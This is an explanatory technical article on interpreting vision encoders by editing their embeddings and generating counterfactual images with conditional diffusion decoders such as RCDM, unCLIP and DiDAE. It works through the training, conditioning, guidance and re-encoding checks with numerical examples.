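# Counterfactual images from edited embeddings: using conditional diffusion models to see what a vision model represents

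## Background: encoders, embeddings and diffusion models

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. Other programs use embeddings to classify, search or compare images. People can't tell what the numbers represent by reading them. One way to find out is to change some of them, have a second network generate an image from the edited embedding, and see what changed in the image.

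Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, edited the embedding of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes. Their encoder, a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), turned the photograph into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. They collected the images with the nearest embeddings, in which only one dog wore clothes, and found the positions that were most often non-zero across the group. When they set those positions to zero and generated new images, the dog and the background disappeared and a variety of clothes remained. When they instead filled those positions with the values from the embedding of another, unclothed dog, the new images showed that dog in clothes.

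The procedure is to encode an image x as an embedding h = f(x), edit h into a new vector h′, and use a generative network, the decoder, to draw images from h′. These counterfactual images are then compared with images the decoder draws from the unedited h, rather than with the original photograph, because the decoder introduces errors of its own that would be mistaken for effects of the edit. The final step is to test whether the edit also changes a classifier's decision. The dog experiment stops at the comparison, so it suggests what the changed numbers look like but doesn't show whether any classifier relies on them.

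Later work uses newer encoders and more systematic edits. For example, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) changes an embedding h to h′ = h + δv, where v is a direction in embedding space and δ is how far to move along it.

### Encoders and what they keep

An encoder's embeddings tend to retain the information that its training rewards. In supervised training, people have labelled every image ("lion", "teapot"), and the network's weights change until its output matches the labels. This does little to preserve details that don't help predict the label, such as the wallpaper behind a teapot. Self-supervised training uses no labels. The methods that Bordes and colleagues studied, including SimCLR and DINO, make two altered versions of a photograph, for example one cropped and one turned grey, and train the network to give both similar embeddings.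 This training doesn't involve rebuilding the image, so these encoders come without a decoder for turning embeddings back into images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. One network encodes images, another encodes text, and training moves a photograph's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

During self-supervised training, the encoder usually has two parts. The backbone produces the embedding that people later use. The projector, a small network on top of the backbone, turns this embedding into another vector, and the training objective applies to that second vector. After training, practitioners usually discard the projector because the backbone's embeddings work better for other tasks. According to Bordes and colleagues, the gain is often 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a large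 collection of labelled photographs.

Such comparisons usually use a linear probe. One freezes the encoder's weights, computes embeddings for many labelled images, and trains a simple classifier on them. For each label, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and it picks the label with the largest sum. If the probe does well, the embedding contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Bordes and colleagues tested four self-supervised encoders this way. Probes on the backbone classified between 69.1 and 74.8 percent of ImageNet validation images correctly, and probes on the projector between 61.2 and 64.9 percent. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may still be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Probes can also test only for properties that someone has labelled, which Bordes and colleagues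 give as a reason for generating images instead.

A classifier head is the layer or small model that takes the embedding h and produces the system's decision. It can have exactly the same form as a probe, but a researcher attaches a probe only for analysis. The head usually receives only h, so the image can affect the decision only through h, which makes h an attractive place to intervene.

### How a diffusion model draws an image

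A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, which it learns to do in training. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that this method could produce high-quality images, and their version is simple enough to illustrate with a single pixel.

Take a clean image x, with pixel values that run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). For each pixel draw a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and mix the two:

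x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The index t counts noise levels from 1 to T, and ᾱ_t (read "alpha-bar") falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. In *Diffusion Models*, Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025) build the formula from many small additions of noise. Step t multiplies the image by √α_t, with α_t slightly below 1, and adds noise of variance β_t = 1 − α_t. ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 through α_t. With the formula, one can compute the noisy image at any level without going through the earlier steps. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under that schedule ᾱ_t ends at about 0.00004, which leaves the image at about 0.6 percent of its original strength.

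A network then learns to undo the mixing. It receives the noisy image x_t and the level t and returns a guess, ε̂, at the noise. Training repeats one small exercise a great many times: pick an image and a level at random, add noise, compare the guess with the noise that actually went in, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference. A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image, because one can solve the mixing formula for x:

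x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as mathematically equivalent. In practice the choice can matter. Ho and colleagues tried predicting the clean image early on and got worse pictures.

Suppose a pixel has the value x = 0.5, its noise is ε = 1, and ᾱ_t = 0.64. Then √ᾱ_t = 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱ_t) = 0.6, so the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.8 for the noise, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.65. The error of 0.2 in the noise produces an error of 0.15 in the pixel. At a much higher noise level, ᾱ_t = 0.01, the same error in the noise would shift the clean estimate by about 2, the full range from black to white.

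A single leap from noise to image would therefore go badly wrong, and the sampler takes small steps. It starts from pure noise, x_T, and works down through the levels. At each one the network guesses the noise, and the sampler removes a little of it and adds some fresh noise z, whose strength σ_t is zero at the very last step:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − (β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε̂) / √α_t + σ_t · z

*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes each step in an equivalent and perhaps easier way. The network first predicts the finished image, and the sampler then draws a slightly less noisy version of the current image that fits the prediction. For the pixel above, a step with β_t = 0.004, about the value in Ho and colleagues' schedule at that noise level, moves the value from 1.0 to roughly 0.997 and then adds fresh noise of typical size 0.06. Producing a picture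 takes hundreds of such steps. Some samplers, of which DDIM is the best known, add no fresh noise, so the starting noise x_T determines everything about the image that the network's other inputs don't. It therefore serves as a noise code for the image.

On its own, a diffusion model generates a random plausible image. To turn it into a decoder, we give the network the embedding h as an input alongside x_t and t, and train it on images paired with their embeddings. The noise formula and the loss do not change, and the network can use h to lower its error. RCDM, the decoder that produced the dog images, works this way. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method, keeping the encoder (CLIP, for instance) frozen and training only the diffusion model.

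### Why an embedding has no single inverse

In general, no function can run the encoder backwards and return *the* image for a given h, because an encoder that is good at recognition gives nearly the same embedding to many images, such as the same dog a few pixels further left or on grass of a slightly different green. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) produced five different reconstructions of one photograph from the 1,000 numbers that AlexNet, an early image classifier, computes just before its final probabilities. They wrote that all five were "practically equivalent" to the model.

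Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to map each embedding to a single image with the smallest possible squared error. The exact solution is the average of all natural images that fit the embedding. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in half of those images and black (−1) in the other half. Guessing white gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, while guessing grey (0) always gives 1. The network therefore learns to output grey, even though the pixel is grey in none of the images. This averaging blurs the output, and Dosovitskiy and Brox used the amount of blur to measure how much the embedding leaves out. That works for broad questions, such as whether a layer keeps colour, but less well for an edit, whose effect may well be finer than the blur.

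Other early methods chose their one image differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the embedding matched, with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the result looking natural. When they lowered the penalty considerably, the embeddings still matched very well, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a decoder against a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). This gave much sharper pictures. They also measured errors in the picture and in its embedding, on a scale where a randomly chosen test image would score 100 percent. For one of AlexNet's upper layers, pixel optimisation had a picture error of 80 percent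 and an embedding error of 19 percent, while the GAN decoder had errors of 55 and 48 percent, so a better likeness came with a worse match to the embedding. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) replaced the hand-made penalty with an untrained convolutional network, whose structure alone favours natural-looking images. Bordes and colleagues compared it with their own decoder and object that it needs a fresh optimisation for every picture and produces low-quality pictures.

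If a pixel is equally likely to be white or black, a decoder that samples should make it white in about half of its images and black in the rest, instead of grey in all of them, so each image can be sharp. A diffusion model can do this even though it is also trained with squared error. Early in sampling, when x_t is nearly all noise, the model's estimate of the clean pixel is close to grey, but the sampler moves only a little way towards that estimate. If x_t then happens to shift towards white, the next estimate shifts the same way, and after enough steps the pixel is white.

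Dosovitskiy and Brox had already noted in the GAN paper that the training data contain only one image for each embedding, so nothing in their loss made the decoder produce several. They expected that feeding it random noise as well would not help, and they left the problem open. Diffusion training makes direct use of the noise but does not remove the problem entirely. A network with unlimited capacity could in principle learn to return the one training image that belongs to each training embedding. A real network has to handle similar embeddings with the same weights, which presumably produces much of the variety among its samples. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that variety reflects image differences that have little effect on the embedding, and how much reflects tendencies the decoder learned in training.

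### Two senses of "counterfactual"

In statistics and in ordinary speech, a counterfactual is usually a claim about the world, such as "had the patient not taken the drug, she would have stayed ill." Supporting such a claim requires knowing what causes what. People who explain machine-learning models use the word for a weaker claim. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimal but meaningful change to an input that alters a model's decision. If adding glasses to a picture switches a face classifier's output from "young" to "old", that is a fact about the classifier, whether or not age makes people wear glasses.

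Images from edited embeddings are counterfactual in the second sense. The picture of the second dog in clothes shows how one particular decoder renders a contrast between two vectors, not how that dog would look if someone dressed it. This usage is also looser than Jeanneret and colleagues' definition, since the edit need not be minimal and no decision has to change.

DiME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, starts from a classifier's decision and searches for a realistic image that reverses it. The search uses the classifier's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the pixels would affect the output, and it determines how the embedding changes. With an embedding edit, the researcher chooses the change in h and then checks whether the decision flips. The two approaches can fail in different ways. A search over pixels may end in an adversarial example, an image with a faint pattern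 that changes the classifier's decision but that no person can see. DiME therefore relies on a diffusion model to keep its changes visible and realistic. An embedding edit may produce a vector h′ unlike the embedding of any real image, and the decoder will still generate an image from it.

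## Training a diffusion model to draw images from an embedding

Training the decoder requires a collection of images and the frozen encoder. One training step goes like this:

1. Pick an image x and pass it through the frozen encoder to get h = f(x).
2. Pick a noise level t and some noise ε at random, and mix the noise with x to get the noisy image x_t.
3. Give x_t, t and h to the decoder, which returns its guess at the noise.
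4. Measure the squared difference between the guess and ε, and adjust the decoder's weights to reduce it. Leave the encoder's weights alone.

Averaged over images, noise levels and noise, the quantity that training reduces is

L(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, f(x)) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the decoder, θ stands for its weights and E for the average. The encoder receives the clean image and the decoder the noisy one, so h can supply information that the noise has hidden.

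Suppose a pixel is white (1) in half of the training images and black (−1) in the other half, and the decoder can tell which from h. At ᾱ_t = 0.01 the noisy pixel is 0.1 · x + 0.995 · ε. Without h, the best estimate of x is close to grey (0), which is off by about 1, so the noise estimate is off by about 0.1 and its squared error is about 0.01. With h, the decoder can recover the noise exactly. At a very low noise level the noisy pixel is already clearly white or black, so h adds nothing. The decoder therefore depends on h mostly at the higher noise levels, where the sampler determines the content and layout of the picture.

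Step 4 keeps the encoder frozen because the loss falls whenever h contains more detail about the pixels. If training also updated the encoder's weights, the encoder would begin to store whatever helps with denoising, such as the wallpaper behind a teapot. The pictures would become more accurate, but they would reflect a different encoder from the one under study. A classifier head trained on the original embeddings would also no longer fit the new ones. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, whose method is called DiDAE, gives the same reason for freezing the encoder, which is that an edit to h is then an edit to what the existing model computes. Diffusion autoencoders, by contrast, train the encoder and decoder together. Freezing also saves computation, since one can compute every embedding once and store it.

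With enough data and a large enough network, the prediction that minimises the loss is the average noise given x_t and h. Sampling with this prediction produces images from p(x | h), the distribution of training images with that embedding. The decoder's images therefore depend on its training set as well as on the encoder. Every h in training comes from a real image, so the decoder is never trained on edited embeddings.

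### RCDM

RCDM, the decoder that produced the pictures of dogs in clothes, follows this method. Bordes and colleagues built it from ADM, an image generator that Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021. ADM is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size. The stages consist of residual blocks, and each block computes a correction and adds it to its input.

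In RCDM, a fully connected layer first reduces the 2,048 numbers of the ResNet-50 embedding to 512. These go to every residual block through conditional batch normalisation, which takes the place of ADM's own normalisation layers. Inside the network, an image consists of many channels, which are grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images. The conditional version then multiplies the channel by one number and adds another, both computed from the embedding:

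a′ = γ(h) · (a − μ) / σ + β(h)

Here a is a value in the channel, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Each channel gets one γ and one β, which apply at every position in the picture, so the embedding can strengthen or suppress a pattern everywhere. The rest of the network determines where the pattern appears.

Reducing the embedding to 512 numbers limits what an edit can show. A linear map from 2,048 numbers to 512 has at least 1,536 independent directions along which the input can change without changing the output. An edit along one of these directions leaves the picture unchanged, even if it would change a classifier's output. Training should favour keeping the directions most useful for distinguishing images, so little useful information may be lost in practice. But when an edit has no visible effect, the cause could be this layer rather than the encoder.

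Bordes and colleagues also tried supplying h through ADM's time-step embedding, a vector that encodes the noise level t and goes to every block. Class-conditional ADM adds a learned vector for the class label to this embedding, and they replaced that vector with a linear map of h. With DINO's backbone at 128 × 128 pixels, images from the two versions showed no significant difference. They used conditional batch normalisation in most experiments so that they could compare RCDM fairly with IC-GAN, an earlier generator with the same mechanism. IC-GAN also generates images from embeddings, but its training pairs each embedding with up to 50 neighbouring images, whereas RCDM's pairs each embedding only with its own image. IC-GAN therefore generates images from a broad neighbourhood of the original.

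RCDM uses no labels, so it suits encoders that were also trained without them. It also doesn't use classifier guidance, in which the gradients of an image classifier push each denoising step towards a chosen class. This guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images, and Bordes and colleagues considered it too demanding to retrain self-supervised models on such images.

Each encoder, and each layer studied within it, needs its own RCDM, so the backbone and the projector of the same network had separate ones. Differences between pictures from two encoders could in principle come partly from the RCDMs, though a large effect is less likely because their design and settings are identical.

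To check image quality, they compared RCDM with generators that need no input image. They added slight random noise to embeddings of training images and decoded the results. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores for closer matches. RCDM scored 19.0, IC-GAN 20.8 and ADM 26.8. The comparison somewhat favors RCDM, because ADM generated images without any information from a real one, but conditioning on a large vector clearly did not make the images worse.

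Bordes and colleagues also tested whether poor images were the fault of the decoder or the encoder. An RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs did badly with segmentation masks from Cityscapes, which show street scenes with flat colours marking roads, cars and people. They then trained another RCDM on the masks, using the same DINO encoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet. This decoder reproduced the masks almost exactly, so the embedding had contained information that the first decoder could not draw. They recommend training or fine-tuning the decoder on the kind of images one wants to study.

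### unCLIP and the decoders that anyone can download

Some encoders already have a trained decoder. The best-known design is unCLIP, which OpenAI used in DALL-E 2 and which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. A network called the prior turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and a diffusion decoder draws a picture from that embedding. CLIP stays frozen throughout. To study CLIP itself, a researcher can skip the prior and give the decoder a real image's embedding, either edited or unchanged.

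The decoder is a modified version of GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier text-to-image diffusion model, and it draws at 64 × 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024, using only the smaller picture and not the caption or the embedding. These models supply most of the fine texture in a finished image, so that texture is weak evidence about what CLIP represents.

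Like GLIDE, the decoder can take the caption as an input. Ramesh and colleagues thought this might supply information that CLIP misses, such as which colour belongs to which object, but it helped little. When studying the embedding, it is better to leave the caption out so that it cannot affect the picture.

One of their experiments suggests how such a decoder handles vectors it did not train on. CLIP places captions and images in the same space, so the decoder can take a caption's embedding in place of an image's. In a small version of the system, caption embeddings produced reasonable images, but they were worse than those from the prior's image embeddings, with an FID of 16.55 compared with 7.99. Edited embeddings may degrade the images in the same way.

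*Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system, with code and weights released under a licence that permits commercial use. Kandinsky is a latent diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion model adds and removes noise in that grid, and the autoencoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. The version in the paper draws from the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model, but also takes two text embeddings. These have to stay the same when one compares a picture drawn from an edited image embedding with one drawn from the original.

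Kandinsky 2.2 pairs the decoder with a bigger encoder, CLIP ViT-bigG/14. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used Kandinsky 2.2 to draw pictures from the encoder's internal parts without training anything. Stability AI's Stable unCLIP is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned to accept CLIP image embeddings.

These decoders save much work, but each works only with the encoder it was trained on. The same position in two encoders' embeddings has unrelated meanings, even when both encoders are versions of CLIP. Kandinsky therefore cannot draw images from the embeddings of DINO or a hospital's own classifier. Takatsuki and colleagues leave to future work the encoders that have no ready-made decoder.

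### How the embedding enters the network

Normalisation layers are one common entrance. For pictures of faces, DiDAE uses a form called adaptive group normalisation, in which the embedding only multiplies:

a′ = z_s · (t_s · GroupNorm(a) + t_b)

Each channel has its own t_s and t_b, which come from the noise level, and its own z_s, which comes from the embedding. If a normalised value is 1.5, t_s is 1.2, t_b is 0.1 and z_s is 2, the result is 2 × (1.2 × 1.5 + 0.1) = 3.8. An edit that lowers z_s to 0 sets the channel to 0 across the whole image.

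The image embedding can also enter the network through the time-step embedding, as in RCDM's alternative version. unCLIP and Kandinsky both add a projection of the CLIP embedding to the time-step embedding. Like normalisation, this method is limited because it gives every position in the image the same information.

Attention can give different positions in the picture different information. The network turns the embedding into one or more tokens, which are vectors of a fixed size. For each position, it computes a query, compares it with a key from every token, and converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted sum of the tokens' contents. This is called cross-attention because the tokens come from outside the picture.

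With a single token, though, the attention weight is always 1, so every position receives the same vector and cross-attention has no advantage over adding the embedding directly. unCLIP turns the CLIP embedding into four tokens and appends them to the caption's tokens, so positions can weight the four differently. Because all four come from one embedding, they cannot add information about the picture that the embedding lacks.

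There is little evidence on which way of feeding the embedding into the diffusion model works best for studying an encoder. Bordes and colleagues compared two methods on one encoder and judged the results by looking at samples. Neither method used attention to bring in the embedding. Their comparison makes a large difference between the two methods unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### One vector or a grid of patches

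The decoders so far take a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole image. The larger CLIP models and DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder from Meta, are vision transformers, which also compute a vector, called a patch token, for each small square patch of the image. The base version of DINOv2 produces 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total, as many as a 256 × 256 colour image contains.

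A grid that large can preserve much more of the layout than a single vector. In *DINO Forcing Flow Models*, Ghosh, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) trained image generators that take DINOv2's patch tokens as extra channels alongside the noisy image, so each position receives its own token. The generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Normally the model predicts the tokens as it generates the image. When the researchers gave it a photograph's real tokens and no class label, it redrew the photograph.

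The match was recognisable but inexact. The better of two versions reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 16.86 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 14 percent of the range from black to white. Ghosh and colleagues say this shows "very good local information". The model received real tokens in only 5 percent of its training, so a decoder trained on them throughout would probably produce a closer match.

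Zheng and colleagues introduced the representation autoencoder (RAE) in 2025. A diffusion model learns to generate grids of DINOv2 patch tokens, and a second, non-diffusion network turns each grid into one image. A researcher could edit the tokens of a real photograph and pass them directly to this second network, without any sampling. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) note in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* that this network may distort the colours of images unlike those in its training set.

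With patch tokens, an edit can target one part of an image, for example by changing the tokens over a dog's head but not those over the grass. A pooled vector has no separate entries for different regions, so editing it is better suited to changing properties of the whole image or its main object. Any effect such an edit has on position depends on how the encoder represents position.

Local edits pose a separate problem because neighbouring tokens overlap in content. Calvo-González and Fleuret found that the similarity between DINOv2 tokens falls steadily with distance. If someone edits only the tokens that cover a dog's coat, the tokens around them may still contain traces of the old coat, giving the decoder a combination that no real image would produce.

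Their own model, FlatDINO, compresses the 256 tokens into 32. To find out what each of the 32 represents, they set one at a time to zero, reconstructed the grid, and measured how much each patch changed, averaged over 10,000 images. Most tokens affected one connected region. One affected the whole image, though in individual pictures its influence was concentrated on the background. In a version with 16 tokens, most covered horizontal stripes instead. The layout thus depends on the number of tokens, so it reflects the compression as much as it reflects DINOv2.

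The choice of which kind of embedding to edit also depends on the classifier's input. Many classifiers take the CLS token, the single vector that DINOv2 computes for the whole image. FlatDINO discards this token, and editing the patch tokens does not change it. For natural images, DiDAE combines the two kinds of embedding. Its diffusion model generates a grid of CLIP patch tokens, as an RAE does, but is conditioned on the pooled CLIP embedding. The researcher edits the pooled embedding, and the diffusion model generates a new grid to match.

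### Data and computing needs

The published figures differ widely between systems:

| Decoder | Embedding | What it denoises | Data and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCDM, for DINO and others | ResNet-50 backbone, 2,048 numbers | Pixels, at 128 × 128 or 256 × 256 | ImageNet, with ADM's training settings |
| unCLIP | CLIP, 1,024 numbers | Pixels, at 64 × 64, then two enlargements | Roughly 650 million captioned images for DALL-E 2 |
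| Kandinsky | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Compressed image | 1.22 billion parameters in the U-Net, 3.3 billion in the whole system |
| DiDAE, for faces | CLIP ViT-L/14, 768 numbers | Pixels, at 128 × 128 | CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs |
| DiDAE, for natural images | CLIP ViT-L/14, 768 numbers | 16 × 16 grid of patch tokens | 1.24 billion parameters, 46 passes through the data, about 118 million samples |

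The figure of 650 million comes from *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field. DALL-E 2 had to draw almost anything a user might describe, but a decoder built to study one encoder on one kind of image can be much smaller, as RCDM and DiDAE's face decoder show.

Very small collections are not enough, however. For microscope images of tissue, a DiDAE decoder trained from scratch on 1,000 image patches did not produce usable images. DiDAE instead took a latent diffusion model already trained on such images and fine-tuned it to accept embeddings from PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology.

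The amount of computation also depends on what the model denoises. Calvo-González and Fleuret report that a diffusion model working on FlatDINO's 32 tokens needs about an eighth as much computation per pass as one working on all 256, and up to 4.5 times less per training step. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Classifier-free guidance

Many conditional diffusion models, including unCLIP, use classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures sharper and ties them more closely to the condition. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to get the effect of classifier guidance without a classifier. During training, a blank, written ∅, sometimes replaces the condition, so that the same network learns to denoise with and without the condition. Ramesh and colleagues give the rate for unCLIP as 10 percent of training examples in one passage of their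 paper and 5 percent in another. They used either a vector of zeros or a learned vector as the blank. In training DiDAE's decoder for natural images, a learned vector replaces the condition 10 percent of the time.

At every sampling step the network then makes two guesses at the noise, and the sampler combines them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, t, h) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)

The weight w sets the strength of the guidance. At w = 0, the formula returns the ordinary guess made with the embedding. Larger values move the result further in the same direction, away from the guess made without the embedding. Other authors write the strength as s = 1 + w, so guidance is off at s = 1. *Can Diffusion Model Conditionally Generate Astrophysical Images?* (2023) describes both conventions.

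Suppose a noisy pixel is 1.0 at ᾱ_t = 0.64, and the network predicts a noise of 0.8 with the embedding and 1.0 without it. The predicted clean pixel is then 0.65 with the embedding and 0.5 without it. At w = 2, the combined noise prediction is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 1.0 = 0.4, which makes the clean pixel 0.95. Using the embedding alone lightens the pixel by 0.15, and guidance triples that increase to 0.45.

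Guidance also narrows the range of samples. Each step follows p(x_t | h) multiplied by (p(x_t | h) / p(x_t)) to the power w. The second factor favours images that are much more likely with this embedding than without it over images that fit the embedding but would be common anyway. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) demonstrates the effect on an artificial data set of two classes of points in a plane. Guidance removed the samples that lay outside the data, but the remaining samples crowded into the centre and left much of the true distribution uncovered.

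Guidance may narrow the variety of images less when the embedding is rich. Ramesh and colleagues increased the guidance on GLIDE, which works from the caption alone, and its pictures of a vase of roses converged on similar camera angles, colours and sizes. When they did the same to unCLIP's decoder with the embeddings held fixed, lighting and shadows became more realistic but the content stayed as varied as before, because each embedding had already determined the content of its picture. This is reassuring for image quality, but much of the variety in this test came from differences between embeddings. Someone studying an encoder usually cares about the variety among pictures from a single embedding, because it indicates what the embedding leaves open. Strong guidance can reduce that variety and make the embedding look more specific than it is.

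Guidance enlarges the effect of an edit, too. If one starts from the same noisy image and computes ε̃ once with h and once with the edited h′, the guess without the embedding cancels out of the difference:

ε̃(h′) − ε̃(h) = (1 + w) · (ε_θ(x_t, t, h′) − ε_θ(x_t, t, h))

At w = 2, a small change in the embedding shifts that step three times as much as it would without guidance. Later steps start from images that have already diverged, so the final pictures may not differ by exactly that factor. DiDAE runs its decoder for natural images at a guidance setting of 2, which doubles or triples the embedding's effect on each step, depending on the convention. The size of a change in those pictures is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the encoder represents it. RCDM avoids this problem because its training never included a blank, so the second guess in the formula doesn't exist and its pictures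 show the embedding's effect at its original strength.

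## Checking that the image matches the embedding it was drawn from

A decoder can draw a sharp, believable picture that doesn't match the embedding it received. Its training reduces errors in the predicted noise, and the encoder never processes the finished pictures during training. The re-encoding check tests for a mismatch by passing an image x̂, drawn from the embedding h, through the same frozen encoder and comparing the result, f(x̂), with h.

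### Distance, cosine similarity and rank

The simplest measure is the squared distance, ‖f(x̂) − h‖², which adds up the squared differences between corresponding numbers. For h = (3, 4) and f(x̂) = (3, 2), it is 0² + 2² = 4. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and about 0.94 in this example. If f(x̂) were (6, 8), the cosine similarity would be exactly 1, but the squared distance would be 25. Cosine similarity suits CLIP, whose training compares only directions, but it doesn't measure errors in length, which may matter to a classifier head that computes weighted sums.

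A distance means little on its own because each encoder has its own scale. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for several encoders. With one large vision transformer, ten photographs of elephants that looked alike to people had an average squared distance of 715.5. With a version of CLIP, the nearest real image to a photograph was about 1.3 away on average.

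We therefore need reference distances from the same encoder. Bordes and colleagues compared RCDM's pictures with random photographs, photographs of the same class, the nearest ImageNet training images, and altered copies of the source photograph. In their examples for DINO's backbone and SimCLR's projector, RCDM's pictures were closer to the requested embedding than any training image was.

The third measure is the source photograph's rank when a large set of real images, including the source, is sorted from nearest to farthest by distance from f(x̂). Rank 1 means that no other image in the set is closer. Because a few very bad ranks can dominate an average, people also report the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank. If four pictures have rank 1 and a fifth has rank 21, the mean rank is 5, but the mean reciprocal rank is 0.81.

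### RCDM's ranks and distances

Bordes and colleagues ranked the source photographs among the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set:

| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

For the four self-supervised encoders, the source almost always came first. For the supervised encoder, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 means the source came first for between 38 and 69 percent of the pictures. Bordes and colleagues attribute the gap to supervised training, which gives images of the same class similar embeddings, so a small error can bring the generated picture closer to a different photograph than to the source. Self-supervised training pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart.

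Shirahama and colleagues later tested RCDM on a supervised ResNet-50 and got a much worse result. They used 200 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The mean squared distance between the requested embedding and the embedding of RCDM's image was 277.2. It was only 70.7 for the nearest real image in the full collections, and 8.6 for images from their own decoder.

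These results can be consistent because a generated picture can rank well and still be far from its target. Suppose the source photograph has embedding h, the nearest other photograph is at a squared distance of 71 from h, and the generated picture is at 277 in a perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the picture and the other photograph is 277 + 71 = 348. The source is closer to the picture, at 277, so it gets rank 1, even though the other photograph matches h far better than the picture does. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so this need not be rare.

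The later test also covers only supervised encoders, the kind on which RCDM already had its worst ranks, and RCDM had not been trained on MS-COCO. The 277.2 figure is good evidence that RCDM's pictures can miss a supervised encoder's embedding by a wide margin. We can infer little from it about RCDM with DINO or SimCLR, for which the ranks are better and the published examples show small distances. An average distance over many photographs would show how closely RCDM's pictures match the embeddings of those two encoders.

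### Searching for a closer match

The decoder of Shirahama and colleagues needs no training for each new encoder. It starts from Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator that works on compressed images, gives it an empty caption, and steers it towards the target embedding h as it draws. At each noise level it goes through these steps:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise, which also gives an estimate of the finished image.
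2. The encoder computes the embedding of that estimate, and the program measures its squared distance from h.
3. The program computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the noisy compressed image, which points in the direction of the fastest increase.
4. The program adds the gradient to the predicted noise. The sampler subtracts predicted noise, so the image moves in the direction that reduces the distance.
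5. The program adds a little fresh noise to return to the previous level, and repeats the steps.

The fourth step uses the formula

ε̃ = ε̂ + w · ∇‖f(x̂_t) − h‖²

where x̂_t is the estimate of the finished image at noise level t. Before adding the gradient, the program scales it to the same length as ε̂ and limits extreme values. The weight w is 4, so the push towards the target is roughly four times as large as the diffusion model's own prediction.

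The first few noise levels largely determine the picture's layout, and a bad layout is hard to correct later. The program therefore repeats the steps 1,000 times at each of the first five levels and 8 times at each of the remaining 995, for a total of 12,960 rounds. One picture took about 8,900 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Making a few pictures this way takes little computation compared with training a diffusion model, but making thousands does not.

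The estimates don't improve steadily, so Shirahama and colleagues keep the one with the smallest distance found along the way. Their mean squared distances are:

| Image | CLIP, ResNet-50 version | Supervised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest estimate during the search | 0.08 | 8.6 |
| Image at the end of the search | 0.25 | 24.4 |
| Nearest real image | about 1.3 | 70.7 |
| RCDM's image | not tested | 277.2 |

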